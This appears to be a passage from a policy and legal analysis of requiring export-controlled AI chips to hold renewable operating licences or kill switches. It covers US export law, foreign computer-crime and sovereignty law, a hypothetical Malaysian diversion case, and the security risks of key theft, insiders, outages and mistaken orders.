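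The same judge dismissed a similar claim two years later in *Parziale v. HP Inc* (2020). According to Mondaq's *Avoiding Claims Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the buyer said he had relied on HP's store page, which warned that cartridges without an HP chip might not work. In *Mobile Emergency Housing Corp. v. HP, Inc* (2021), where two of the plaintiffs were businesses, HP pointed to similar warnings. The plaintiffs replied that they had not bought their printers on HP's website and had no reason to read it. The court let most of their complaint proceed, according to Law Street Media's *Plaintiffs Largely Prevail in HP Printer Firmware Class Action Dismissal Opinion*.

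A chip vendor should therefore be fairly safe against a first buyer who clearly agreed that the chip would stop working if someone diverted it. Agreement to "updates" would not be enough. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* already advises data-centre operators and their suppliers to write audit rights and triggers for suspension or termination into their contracts. Most such clauses end a service or a business relationship, and one that disabled hardware the customer owned would have to be much more explicit.

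The vendor would also be safer with an operating licence that lapses than with a stop command. The claim that survived in San Miguel depended on HP having transmitted something. If a chip slows down because nobody sent it a new licence, its owner would struggle to identify a transmission that caused the damage. The owner could blame the firmware, but if the vendor installed the licence check at the factory, it still owned the chip at the time. The CFAA also bars civil suits over negligent design of hardware or firmware, which might protect a vendor whose licence check failed by mistake. No court seems to have applied any of this to a lapsing licence.

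Commercial law gives some creditors a right to disable goods without going to court. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have largely adopted, a lender can make a borrower's equipment unusable after a default, as long as it does not breach the peace. Companies that lease out business equipment have a similar right. Courts have ruled both for and against suppliers that cut off nonpaying customers electronically. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had remotely deactivated its software after customers stopped paying. That same year a Missouri appeals court upheld damages against a supplier that had locked a customer out of its files over an unpaid bill.

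These rights are of little use against smugglers, who usually pay in full. A vendor that leased its chips would keep ownership and have a much better claim to disable them, though it would need customers willing to rent.

A contract also binds only the parties to it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product, at home or abroad, cannot then use its patents to restrict how owners use or resell it. Lexmark could still sue customers who had broken their contracts with it. Nvidia could similarly sue a first buyer who broke a promise not to divert chips, but the next owner made no such promise. Nvidia might argue that this owner has no licence for the firmware, which is usually copyrighted. That could justify a lawsuit or a refusal to supply updates, but it is a weak basis for shutting down the hardware.

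### A vendor obeying BIS

BIS gets most of its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act. The Act lets the Commerce Secretary impose export licence conditions on both American and foreign companies and "require measures for compliance" with the controls. BIS could therefore plausibly license an AI chip for export only if the chip needed an operating licence to run and the vendor agreed to stop renewing that licence when BIS reported a diversion.

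BIS has set demanding conditions before, including on how buyers use a product after delivery. In January 2026 it began considering licences for some older AI chips to China, on terms that include independent testing in the United States, customer screening and limits on who may use the chips remotely, according to Morrison Foerster. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes an earlier practice that came closer to a functionality restriction. Some exported machines were limited in what they could make, and their users had to print records of the machines' activity for BIS to review. Neither example involved disabling a machine remotely.

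A vendor that accepted such a condition would have to follow it. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* forbids violating the terms of an export licence, and BIS's *Violations* also covers failing to do what a licence or order requires. A vendor that kept renewing operating licences after BIS told it to stop could face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $20 million for a $10 million shipment. Under the U.S. Code, wilful violations can also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

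However, BIS can attach a condition only where there is an export licence. Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia could buy these chips without one, so BIS has no licence to amend for chips they already have.

BIS officials seemed to think in 2024 that they could require monitoring on chips. Alan Estevez, who then headed the agency, said that "you'd have to show that it's workable" before BIS would try to require it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). He presented the obstacle as technical rather than legal. But he was speaking at a news conference, not giving a legal opinion, and monitoring a chip, unlike disabling it, takes nothing away from its owner.

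BIS's authority to order Nvidia to disable chips it has already sold is much less certain, even if Nvidia had the means. The government would rely on its power to require compliance measures, and on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit. Nvidia could argue that the Act regulates exports and transfers, which have already happened, and that if Congress had meant to let an agency disable other people's property, it would have said so plainly.

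Courts have tended to side with the government on exports. Cremean (2026) argues that they will uphold export-related agency decisions, and the Act exempts most of what BIS does from the usual law on judicial review. But under *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency. A judge might accept BIS's view of which exports are dangerous but still reject its claim that "measures for compliance" include disabling a server in Malaysia.

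A vendor that disabled a chip on BIS's orders might still be liable to the chip's owner. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions, protects companies from liability for following orders under it in good faith. The Export Control Reform Act's sections on powers and penalties contain no such protection. If an owner sued under the CFAA, a court would have to decide whether a government order can replace the owner's authorization. No court appears to have decided this in a similar case.

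### The ban on using or servicing a diverted chip

General Prohibition Ten, one of ten basic rules in the export regulations, already restricts what people may do with a diverted chip. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, use, store, transport or "otherwise service" an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

The rule makes denying support to diverted chips a legal duty for Nvidia as well as a company policy. Repairing a chip it knew had been diverted would almost certainly count as servicing it. The rule does not require Nvidia to disable the chip, and an update that slowed the chip down might itself count as a service. A careful vendor would get BIS's written permission before sending such an update.

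BIS also applies the rule to foreign users. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned people and companies "in the United States and abroad" that merely using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could bring prosecution, fines or a loss of export privileges. BIS considers it likely that making those chips violated US rules. The same reasoning would apply to a smuggled Nvidia chip once its holder knew it had been smuggled.

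BIS therefore already claims the power to forbid a company in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur to use a diverted chip. It enforces the ban by threatening the company. The threat can matter a great deal to a firm that buys American technology, but very little to one that already gets its chips from smugglers.

### A US agency acting by itself

The CFAA makes an exception for "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. BIS probably qualifies, since its agents can carry firearms and make arrests. But the exception only lifts the CFAA's ban, so the agency would still need authority from another law. It is also unclear whether a vendor could rely on the exception when acting for an agency.

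The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department "inspect, search, detain, seize" controlled items. The government might call a remote shutdown a kind of seizure, but officers normally seize goods by taking possession of them. The Act lets officials investigate abroad only in ways "consistent with applicable law". A BIS agent could not lawfully enter a Malaysian data centre and unplug the servers without local permission, and would have trouble explaining why shutting them down over the internet was different.

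Forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the government, is a less direct route. If the United States owned the chips, it could authorize disabling them, which would remove much of the CFAA problem. Under the Export Control Reform Act, criminal forfeiture requires a conviction and covers only the convicted person's property, including illegally exported items. The government's claim can date back to the crime, so it may also cover chips that the smuggler has since sold. But a later owner can keep the chips by proving that they paid for them and had no reasonable cause to believe they were subject to forfeiture.

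A law in Title 22 of the U.S. Code lets the government seize unlawfully exported goods and take ownership of them without convicting anyone. A buyer who didn't know the chips were smuggled could not use the standard innocent-owner defence, which does not apply to forfeitures under this law. Federal courts can hear forfeiture cases about property in foreign countries, but the government would usually need help from the country where the chips are to get them. A court in Malaysia, for example, would not have to accept an American judgment about who owns them.

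The FBI has changed software on private computers without first asking their owners. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let it delete web shells from hundreds of computers in the United States. Hackers had installed these small programs to control email servers, and the FBI sent each one a command to delete itself. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced a similar operation, which had removed PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers.

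These operations relied on warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, the rule has let a judge approve remote searches outside the judge's district in two situations: when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. The first might apply to a smuggler who hides a chip's location. But the rule lets agents search for, seize or copy information, and using it to shut down a working chip would extend it considerably. The FBI removed programs that the owners didn't want and left their computers running.

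The rule also does not clearly apply abroad. When the Justice Department proposed amending it in 2013, the department said the amendment did not purport to authorize searches of devices in foreign countries. Other countries have taken part in some malware removals, and similar cooperation is the more obvious model for disabling a chip in Malaysia.

A president could instead order an intelligence agency or the military to disable chips in a foreign data centre. Congress has passed separate laws on covert action and military cyber operations, and neither requires a warrant. Foreign companies operating abroad also have little protection under the US Constitution. Such an operation would need a way into the machines and would be a hostile act towards another country rather than ordinary export enforcement.

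### The law where the chip is

Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act 1997 makes it an offence to knowingly cause an unauthorized modification of a computer's contents, including a temporary change or one that impairs the computer's normal operation. A change is unauthorized if the person who causes it has no right to decide on it and lacks the consent of someone who does. The Act applies to foreigners acting from abroad if the computer is in Malaysia. The offence normally carries up to seven years in prison. The government has been planning to replace the Act, so these details may change.

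A command from California that slowed a server in Johor would fit this offence quite well, unless the server's owner had agreed to it. An order from BIS would not count as consent under Malaysian law. The offence would be harder to apply to a lapsed licence, because the vendor would have made its last change to the chip before selling it.

China has a similar offence, and its Cybersecurity Law also forbids providers of network products to install malicious programs. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutor's office treats a program as destructive if it triggers automatically under preset conditions and damages a system's functions. A licence check that shuts down a chip on expiry could fit that description. The vendor would reply that it had disclosed the check to its customers, but this would be less persuasive if the check was meant to stop chips from working in China.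 It might also argue that it never provided the product in China if smugglers took it there.

Another risk is China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids companies to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue. A BIS order might therefore strengthen a vendor's legal position in the United States but weaken it in China. A company with no business in China could perhaps ignore this, but Nvidia has staff there and wants to sell there.

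In the European Union, the question would arise before a chip went on sale. The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require manufacturers of digital products to guard against unauthorized access and keep essential functions available even after an attack. The Act does not mention kill switches, and a vendor could argue that a well-protected operating licence, clearly described to buyers, meets these requirements. A regulator might reasonably ask what would happen to European customers if the licensing office went offline or someone stole its keys. National authorities can order a product off the market if it poses a significant cybersecurity risk.

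A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise seriously hindering a computer system "without right". The owner or national law can authorise this, but an American order alone can't.

### Would it violate another country's sovereignty?

Governments often apply their laws to conduct abroad, especially conduct that threatens their security. American export controls, for example, forbid a Thai company from sending an H100 to China. Enforcing those laws on another country's territory is more restricted. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. This is why police need permission to make an arrest abroad.

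Governments disagree about whether that principle covers a command sent through a network. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can break. The experts agreed that disabling another country's equipment sometimes breaks this rule, but not on how serious the loss must be. France takes the broader view that a foreign state's digital operation can violate its sovereignty by causing effects on French territory. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, but accepts that some cyber operations are unlawful for other reasons. In 2020 the US Defense Department's general counsel said there was not enough state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits cyber operations in another country without its consent.

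In the experts' view, permanently disabling a chip would be the clearest violation, since its owner would have to replace it. A reversible speed limit would be more debatable. If the chip slowed down because its licence had lapsed, the US government could argue that it had done nothing in the other country and had only declined to renew the licence. The other government could answer that the United States had deliberately arranged for the slowdown.

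Sovereignty in this sense limits states, not companies. If Nvidia disabled a chip on its own initiative, it might break Malaysian law, but the United States would normally not be responsible. If Nvidia acted on BIS's instructions, international law would probably treat the shutdown as an act of the United States. A BIS order would therefore strengthen Nvidia's legal position in the United States but give Malaysia grounds for a complaint against the US government.

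Some objections would remain even if the shutdown were lawful. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes tracking and remote disabling as a large transfer of power to the United States, and expects that Washington could direct companies to disable chips in a war. He compares this with European worries about the American F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but leaves the countries that fly it dependent on American maintenance, software updates and data. Legality would do little to reassure a European government that had the same worry about its data centres.

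The simplest way to deal with the sovereignty problem is to get the other government's consent. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025, so it already has a stake in preventing diversion. An agreement could let Malaysian officials review the evidence and approve each restriction under their own law, though China would be very unlikely to sign a similar one.

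### A Malaysian firm's servers stop working

Suppose a company in Singapore receives 20 servers under an export licence that allows their use only there. The servers contain 160 chips, a future version of the H100 that needs an operating licence. The company sells the servers to a trader, who takes them to Malaysia without authorization and resells them to a local firm. The trader's papers look convincing, and the firm pays a normal price of about $2.4 million to $2.9 million. Every month the trader sends the firm files that renew the operating licences, but describes them as maintenance. After six months, BIS discovers the diversion and orders the vendor to stop renewing the licences, and the servers become extremely slow.

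The firm probably owns the servers. The Singapore company bought them from the vendor, and breaking export rules does not usually stop a seller from passing on ownership. Even if that company lied to the vendor to get them, Malaysia's Sale of Goods Act 1957 would generally protect a later buyer who acted in good faith, unless the vendor had already cancelled the first sale. The firm probably would not own the servers if someone had stolen them, because a thief normally has no ownership to pass on.

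| Who could claim | Against whom | On what basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The trader | Malaysian sales law | The trader may have disappeared |
| The firm | The vendor, in Malaysia | Interference with its property; a criminal complaint | The vendor sent no command |
| The firm | The vendor, in the United States | Damage under the CFAA | No transmission, and an order from BIS |
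| The firm | The US government | Compensation for its losses | Limits on claims from abroad |
| The vendor | The Singapore company | Breach of a promise not to divert | Proving what that company knew |
| BIS | The firm | Using a chip it knows to be diverted | Proving knowledge before the shutdown |
| Malaysia | The United States | Violation of sovereignty | No agreed rule, and no command |

The firm's best claim is against the trader. Malaysian law implies into most sales a promise that the seller has the right to sell and that the buyer can use the goods undisturbed. Malaysian judges often consult English decisions. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v United Paints* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that a supplier broke the second promise by fitting a time lock to a customer's computer system during a dispute. Here, the trader did not install the lock, but it sold servers that somebody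 else could disable. Winning would help the firm only if the trader still had money.

The firm would argue, in a claim against the vendor, that it never agreed to any restriction. That argument would be strong if the vendor had sent a stop command. If the licence had lapsed instead, the vendor could reply that the chips worked as it had designed and advertised them, and that it owed no further licences to a company it had never dealt with. It could also argue that the firm should have asked where the monthly files came from. A warning on each server and a public register where buyers could check the server's status would strengthen the vendor's defence, and might have prevented the sale.

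Suing the US government would be harder. The law that lets people claim damages from it for wrongful acts excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected a claim from an Uzbek woman who said officials had destroyed her café at the American embassy's request. The court held that a foreigner seeking compensation for property taken abroad needs a substantial connection to the United States. Owning American chips might not be enough. A Malaysian court would probably treat the BIS order as a sovereign act and refuse to hear a claim over it.

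BIS could bring its own claim against the firm, depending on what the firm knew. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that knowledge under the export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also tells companies to look for "red flags" in a transaction. A normal price and good paperwork count in the firm's favour, while unexplained licence files count against it.

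Once BIS tells the firm what happened, the firm's legal position becomes much worse. If it removed the licence check and restarted the servers, it would be knowingly using diverted chips. General Prohibition Ten also covers selling and storing them, so the firm could not safely return them to the trader or even keep them in a warehouse without permission.

The firm should therefore ask BIS for authorization before it sues anyone. BIS could approve the servers for use where they are and tell the vendor to resume the operating licences, perhaps on condition that the firm accepts inspections and helps identify the trader. That would serve the purpose of the controls as long as BIS would have approved the firm as a customer anyway. The export rules allow BIS to do this but do not require it. If BIS refused, the firm would own 160 chips that it could not use under American rules.

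## What new security weaknesses would it create?

The Malaysian firm lost the use of its servers because officials chose to stop renewing their licences. A lawful owner could also lose the use of its chips without any government decision, if a thief stole a critical key, a programmer made a mistake in the licensing code or the licence issuer's computers went down. Smugglers want the same chip models that American companies, hospitals and allied armed forces use, so anyone who took control of the mechanism could disable those users' chips too.

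### The case Nvidia and its allies make

Nvidia supports this objection by listing places where its GPUs are already used, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. It argues that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure can't bring down a whole system. It argues that a built-in switch would undermine this, because owners could not remove it and a single flaw could disable every chip that has one. Nvidia compares this to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as the remote-wipe feature on a phone.

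The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which also opposes backdoors in encryption, made a similar case against the Chip Security Act as introduced, when the bill still called for a study of functionality restrictions. The Center focuses more on the risk to legitimate buyers. Manufacturers would sell the same products in the United States and allied countries, so a hostile state that found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to locate sensitive government and military chips or shut them down. The Center warns that people could die if chips used in health care or critical infrastructure were shut down without a proper fallback. It adds that older chips could keep their flaws even after Congress or BIS updated the rules, leaving security teams to deal with them.

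An operating licence aimed at smuggling would go into AI chips covered by the export controls, which probably leaves out the much smaller processors in most scanners, game consoles and casino machines. Both accounts therefore exaggerate how far a restriction would reach, as when the Center writes that attackers could make "all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". But a hospital could still depend on restricted chips without owning any, if it sends its scans to a cloud service that runs on H100s. If that cloud company's chips stopped, many such customers would lose their service at once.

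The security weaknesses depend on whether chips shut down on command or when their licenses expire. If chips obey a stop command, someone who takes over the office that sends it can shut them down, but every chip keeps running if that office goes offline. Under offline licensing, chips need regular license renewals to keep working. An attacker has no stop command to forge, but anything that prevents the issuer from renewing licenses for long enough will stop every chip.

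### Stolen and lost keys

Hackers have already stolen code-signing certificates from Nvidia. In 2022 the group Lapsus$, which was demanding that Nvidia remove its mining limiter, leaked about 20 gigabytes of the company's data. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, the leak included two of these certificates, which are used to verify that a program comes from Nvidia. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports that several security researchers soon found malicious programs signed with them.

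The leak is good evidence that a leading chip company can lose signing material, and that an expiry date doesn't make the material harmless if other software ignores the date. It did not put anyone in control of Nvidia's chips, because the certificates were for Windows drivers and programs, and neither report describes a theft of the keys that sign GPU firmware. The thieves also used the mining limiter to justify their threats, saying they had "decided to help mining and gaming community", according to the security company Venafi. A restriction on AI chips would give thieves a similar pretext and a much more valuable target.

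Someone who stole a licence issuer's key could make licences for smuggled chips and could also disable chips that belong to lawful owners. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware design in which a chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. A thief could sign a licence for a hospital's chip with the highest possible number and only a few minutes of use. If the thief got that file onto the hospital's server, the chip would permanently record the number, use up its few minutes and then reject every genuine licence because its number was too low. Engineers could prevent this by making the chip reject numbers that jump too far ahead, but they would have to add this check before the chips went on sale.

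Losing the key would be worse for lawful owners than having it copied. In his later design with embedded security blocks, Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, in specially protected hardware. Each backup is also another place from which a key could be stolen, so he suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If 1 million chips were split into 20 equal batches, the loss of one key would affect 50,000 of them.

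The two designs differ in how well they could recover. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could sign an update containing a new public key, as long as unlicensed chips could still install updates. Nobody could replace the key in the security blocks' circuits, so that design would leave honest owners with fewer ways to recover, although it better resists tampering in a smuggler's laboratory.

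### Insiders

An attacker may not need to steal a key if someone with access will misuse it. Petrie warns that an employee of a chip manufacturer could add a backdoor to the firmware or produce an altered version with a genuine signature. An official or technician at the licensing office could renew licences for chips known to be diverted, or drop a lawful company from the list. Renewals for diverted chips would be worth a lot of money to a smuggler. At the prices implied by the two largest smuggling cases, 10,000 H100s cost $150 million to $180 million, so a bribe of a few million dollars would add little to the total.

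No licensing system for AI chips exists yet, so there are no documented cases of someone misusing one. The closest parallel is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder and a manager of helping to get servers past the company's compliance staff. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Foreign intelligence services might also recruit or pressure a licensing office's staff. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate whether foreign intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. China rejects the allegations, and no one has established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone obtained Nvidia's secrets. Even if the suspicion proves unfounded, a licensing office should expect spies to take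 an interest in its staff.

The government in charge could also apply pressure. Ansari warns that established AI companies might exploit central control over computing, or that officials might use it to suppress academic and open-source research. Outsiders might find such abuse hard to spot, since a licence withheld for political reasons looks much like one delayed by paperwork.

### Mistakes in the added code, and the Clipper chip

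Licence-checking code has to read files that come from outside the chip, and it runs in firmware, which has extensive control over the hardware. If the code mishandles a malformed licence, an attacker who can send the chip such a file might crash it or, in the worst case, take over the firmware and read the owner's data. The attacker would not need a signing key if the error occurred before the code checked the licence's signature.

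A vendor can also cause this kind of damage by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many computers needed repair by hand. The damage spread quickly because the computers fetched the update automatically. Owners usually choose when to install GPU firmware, so a faulty version would spread more slowly, and a careful vendor would try it on a few thousand chips first. A bug triggered by a date or a counter could still pass such a trial and then stop many chips at once.

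Opponents of chip restrictions more often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let government agents with a wiretap recover the key to each call. According to the Center, in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a design flaw that "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Nvidia writes that flaws in the system could have let malicious parties tamper with the software.

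The researcher was Matt Blaze, and his own account is different. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains that two Clipper chips had to exchange a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" before they could communicate. The field contained the sending chip's serial number, the key to the current call (encrypted with another key that the government held), and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it could not check the encrypted key, so it relied entirely on the checksum.

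A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that someone could feed made-up fields to a chip until one happened to pass, which took about that many attempts. The other chip would then accept the call, even though the field would be useless to a wiretapper. The flaw let users escape the government's access but did not let outsiders listen in.

The government made the same point in June 1994, when NIST, the federal standards agency, published its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement quoted Blaze's draft as saying that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted traffic. The draft also acknowledged that the search took 28 minutes, too long to wait at the start of a phone call. NIST said government researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the feature. NIST had a programme to defend, but its quotations match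 Blaze's later account.

The Clipper chip's known flaw is therefore evidence that people holding a device can defeat a built-in control, but it is little help in judging whether hackers could use the control against them, for example to shut down a hospital's chips. Critics in the 1990s also asked how the government would protect its database of keys, and the same question applies directly to a licence issuer. It was never settled in practice, because only AT&T produced a full product based on Clipper.

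### How long could the licence service be down?

Suppose licences last 30 days, and each owner renews when 15 days are left. Each renewal resets the licence to 30 days, so every working chip normally has between 15 and 30 days left. If the issuer's service fails for less than 15 days, no chips stop. If renewals are spread evenly, a 20-day outage would stop a third of the chips, or about 333,000 out of 1 million, and a 30-day outage would stop them all.

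Longer licences protect lawful owners better but also let smugglers use the chips for longer. The table assumes that a diversion is discovered at a random point between renewals, that the chips stay switched on and that the issuer refuses all further licences.

| Licence length | Time left at renewal | Longest outage that stops nobody | Use left to a smuggler's customer | Average for 10,000 diverted chips |
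|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 to 7 days | 50,000 chip-days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | 225,000 chip-days |
| 30 days | 29 days | 29 days | 29 to 30 days | 295,000 chip-days |
| 180 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 to 180 days | 1.35 million chip-days |

Compared with a 30-day licence renewed at the halfway point, a 180-day licence lets owners keep working through an outage six times as long, but it also gives the smuggler's customer six times as much computing. Renewing the 30-day licence every day instead nearly doubles the outage that owners can survive, while giving the smuggler's customer only about 30% more computing on average and never more than 30 days of it. Early renewal is therefore a better protection than a longer licence, although the issuer would have to sign 15 times as many licences.

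This calculation applies only to chips that stay on. In Petrie's security-block design, a chip loses its allowance when it powers off and needs a fresh reply from the issuer to start again. If servers restart once every 30 days at scattered times, a ten-day outage at the issuer would leave about a third of them unable to restart, whatever the length of their licences. A power cut during the outage would do the same to every chip in the building. The firmware design can avoid this by letting owners store spare licences, but smugglers could store them too.

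A hostile state could also cause the outage on purpose, by attacking the issuer's servers at the start of a war and waiting for the licences of American and allied forces to expire. Petrie suggests satellite links or physically carrying licences on storage devices as a backup. Fifteen days might be enough to get a second office working if it already had the keys and trained staff, but probably not to set one up from nothing.

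### Mistaken orders

Even when the issuer's service works as designed, it can carry out a bad instruction. An official might mistype a range of serial numbers, so that an order meant for 1,000 diverted chips covers 100,000. Or the official might rely on a registry that still lists chips under a previous owner. When Starlink began to accept only registered terminals, some Ukrainian combat positions lost their connection along with the Russian ones.

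A lapsing licence limits this damage better than a stop command, which takes effect as soon as it arrives. In the 30-day example, the owner of a wrongly listed chip would have at least 15 days between the refused renewal and the licence's expiry. The owner would need a clear warning and someone to contact during that time. The issuer's software could also hold any order that covers more chips than the evidence identifies until a second official has checked it. These precautions would not help against an order that officials gave deliberately for a bad reason.

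### Who must agree to a restriction?

The best-known safeguard against thieves and insiders is to require several parties to act together. The Clipper chip had an early version of this. Blaze explains that the government would split each chip's key between two agencies, so an investigator would need both parts to listen to a user's calls.

If three of five organisations must sign a stop command, a thief needs three keys to stop a hospital's chips. Requiring more signatures has a different effect with licences, because a chip stops when its licence isn't signed. The more signatures a licence needs, the fewer organisations have to refuse, or lose their keys, to cut off a lawful owner.

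| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief needs to make free licences | Organisations that can stop renewals by not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With three regulators, any two could cut off all the chips, either because of a political dispute or because both were offline. If all three had to sign, any one of them could cut off the chips alone. Adding organisations improves both figures, as the last row indicates, but then more of them have to keep their systems running every day.

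An issuer could reduce the problem by separating renewal from restriction. The signing organisations would renew every licence automatically unless a chip appeared on an exclusion list, and several of them would have to approve each addition to the list. A single official then couldn't quietly stop a lawful owner's renewals. An organisation that switched off its signing computers could still block licences, so the scheme would need a rule for replacing a signer that stopped responding. Ansari lists unresponsive signers among the unsolved problems of a related idea, in which several parties must approve large training runs. He calls that idea speculative and says nobody has built a prototype.

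### Other safeguards

| Safeguard | Failures it helps with most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing chips instead of stopping them | Outages and mistaken orders | A severe slowdown is nearly a shutdown |
| Independent audit | Mistakes in the code, some insider tampering | Orders that are valid but wrong |
| No access to users' data | Spying by insiders or through stolen keys | Shutdowns of every kind |
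| Exempting domestic chips | All five, for American users | Allied users; smuggling of exempt chips |

The benefit of slowing a chip rather than disabling it depends on how much speed remains. Suppose a hospital's AI model reads a scan in 30 seconds. At half speed it would take a minute, which the hospital could tolerate. At 1% of normal speed, the level in RAND's version of offline licensing, it would take 50 minutes. That speed might let an administrator save data and diagnose the problem, but it would be too slow for an emergency department. A milder limit would protect the hospital better but leave a smuggler's customer with far more computing power. Limiting the links between servers avoids some of this conflict, because a model that fits on one server would run normally while a large training run would slow down.

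O'Gara and colleagues propose routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for equipment such as encryption devices. Petrie also wants auditors and hired attackers with no ties to chip companies, because those companies may care more about keeping costs low and customers undisturbed. With Clipper, for example, the cipher was secret until 1998, and Blaze found the flaw using a sample card from the National Security Agency, which had designed the system and let him publish his results. A licence check needs less secrecy because its strength should depend on its keys. A manufacturer could therefore publish the check's code and circuit designs, much as Nvidia has published the code for its Fleet Intelligence agent so that outsiders can audit it.

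Checking the published code would not prove that the finished chips match it, so auditors would also need to take apart some chips, as Petrie recommends for his security blocks.

Keeping the issuer away from users' data is relatively easy. To renew a licence, the issuer needs to know the chip's identity and perhaps its random number, but not what the chip is computing. Auditors should check that the licence code cannot read the memory where customers keep their models and data. If it cannot, a flaw in that code would expose much less. The issuer would still hold a list of who has which chips, which foreign spies would want. Location verification alone would create a similar list and the same risk.

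Exempting domestic chips would protect American hospitals and armed forces most completely. It would not protect hospitals in Germany or Japan unless the exemption covered allies, but each country added would give smugglers another source of unrestricted chips. Smugglers already get chips from the United States, as the Houston smuggling case showed.

The way a manufacturer exempts chips could also create a weakness. If exempt chips ran a special version of the firmware with no licence check, anyone who got a copy might load it onto a licensed chip of the same model, and the chip would accept it because the signature was genuine. Nvidia similarly undid its own mining limiter with a signed test driver. It would be safer to put the same check in every chip and give exempt ones a very long licence tied to their identity numbers. A stolen key or an outage would then do little immediate harm to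 American users, but a flaw in the code would affect them as much as anyone else.

### Do vendors already have this power?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip security, argues in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that location verification software would use the same authenticated channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation, so it would need no new hardware and create no new hardware vulnerabilities. The group rejects the comparison with Clipper, saying the software would not need special circuits, could not see customers' data and would work openly under the companies' control.

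The Action Fund defends only location checks and says it opposes kill switches. But a supporter of functionality restrictions could use the same argument, because Nvidia already holds the keys that sign GPU firmware, and a thief with those keys could sign a version that disables the chip. A firmware licence could also meet most of the Action Fund's tests for not being another Clipper chip, since it might need no new circuits, would not need to see anyone's data and could be fully public. It would fail the test of owner control, because the owner could not refuse it.

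The reply is a fairly strong answer to fears about stolen keys and corrupt insiders, because customers already face both risks. A thief who stole Nvidia's firmware keys today would still have to get harmful firmware onto each machine. Licensing would make that easier if chips automatically downloaded files from a central service every few weeks, but a data centre could reduce the risk by checking the files before they reached its chips.

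The reply is much weaker when applied to outages and mistaken orders. If Nvidia lost its firmware keys and all its servers, it could not issue updates, but every H100 already in use would keep working. If a licence issuer lost its keys and servers, lawful owners' chips would begin to stop working after 15 days in the example above. Nvidia also has no list of chips to disable, so a clerical error cannot add a hospital's chips to one.

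When Nvidia published its objections in 2025, it accepted only software that was optional and under the user's control. That position has become harder to apply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring tool is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. Their chips still keep running if the tool breaks down. Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts criticise even a location requirement because it could eventually lead to more intrusive mechanisms. The big change for lawful users' security would be making a chip depend on an outside response to keep running.

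## Would it hinder smuggling enough to justify its costs?

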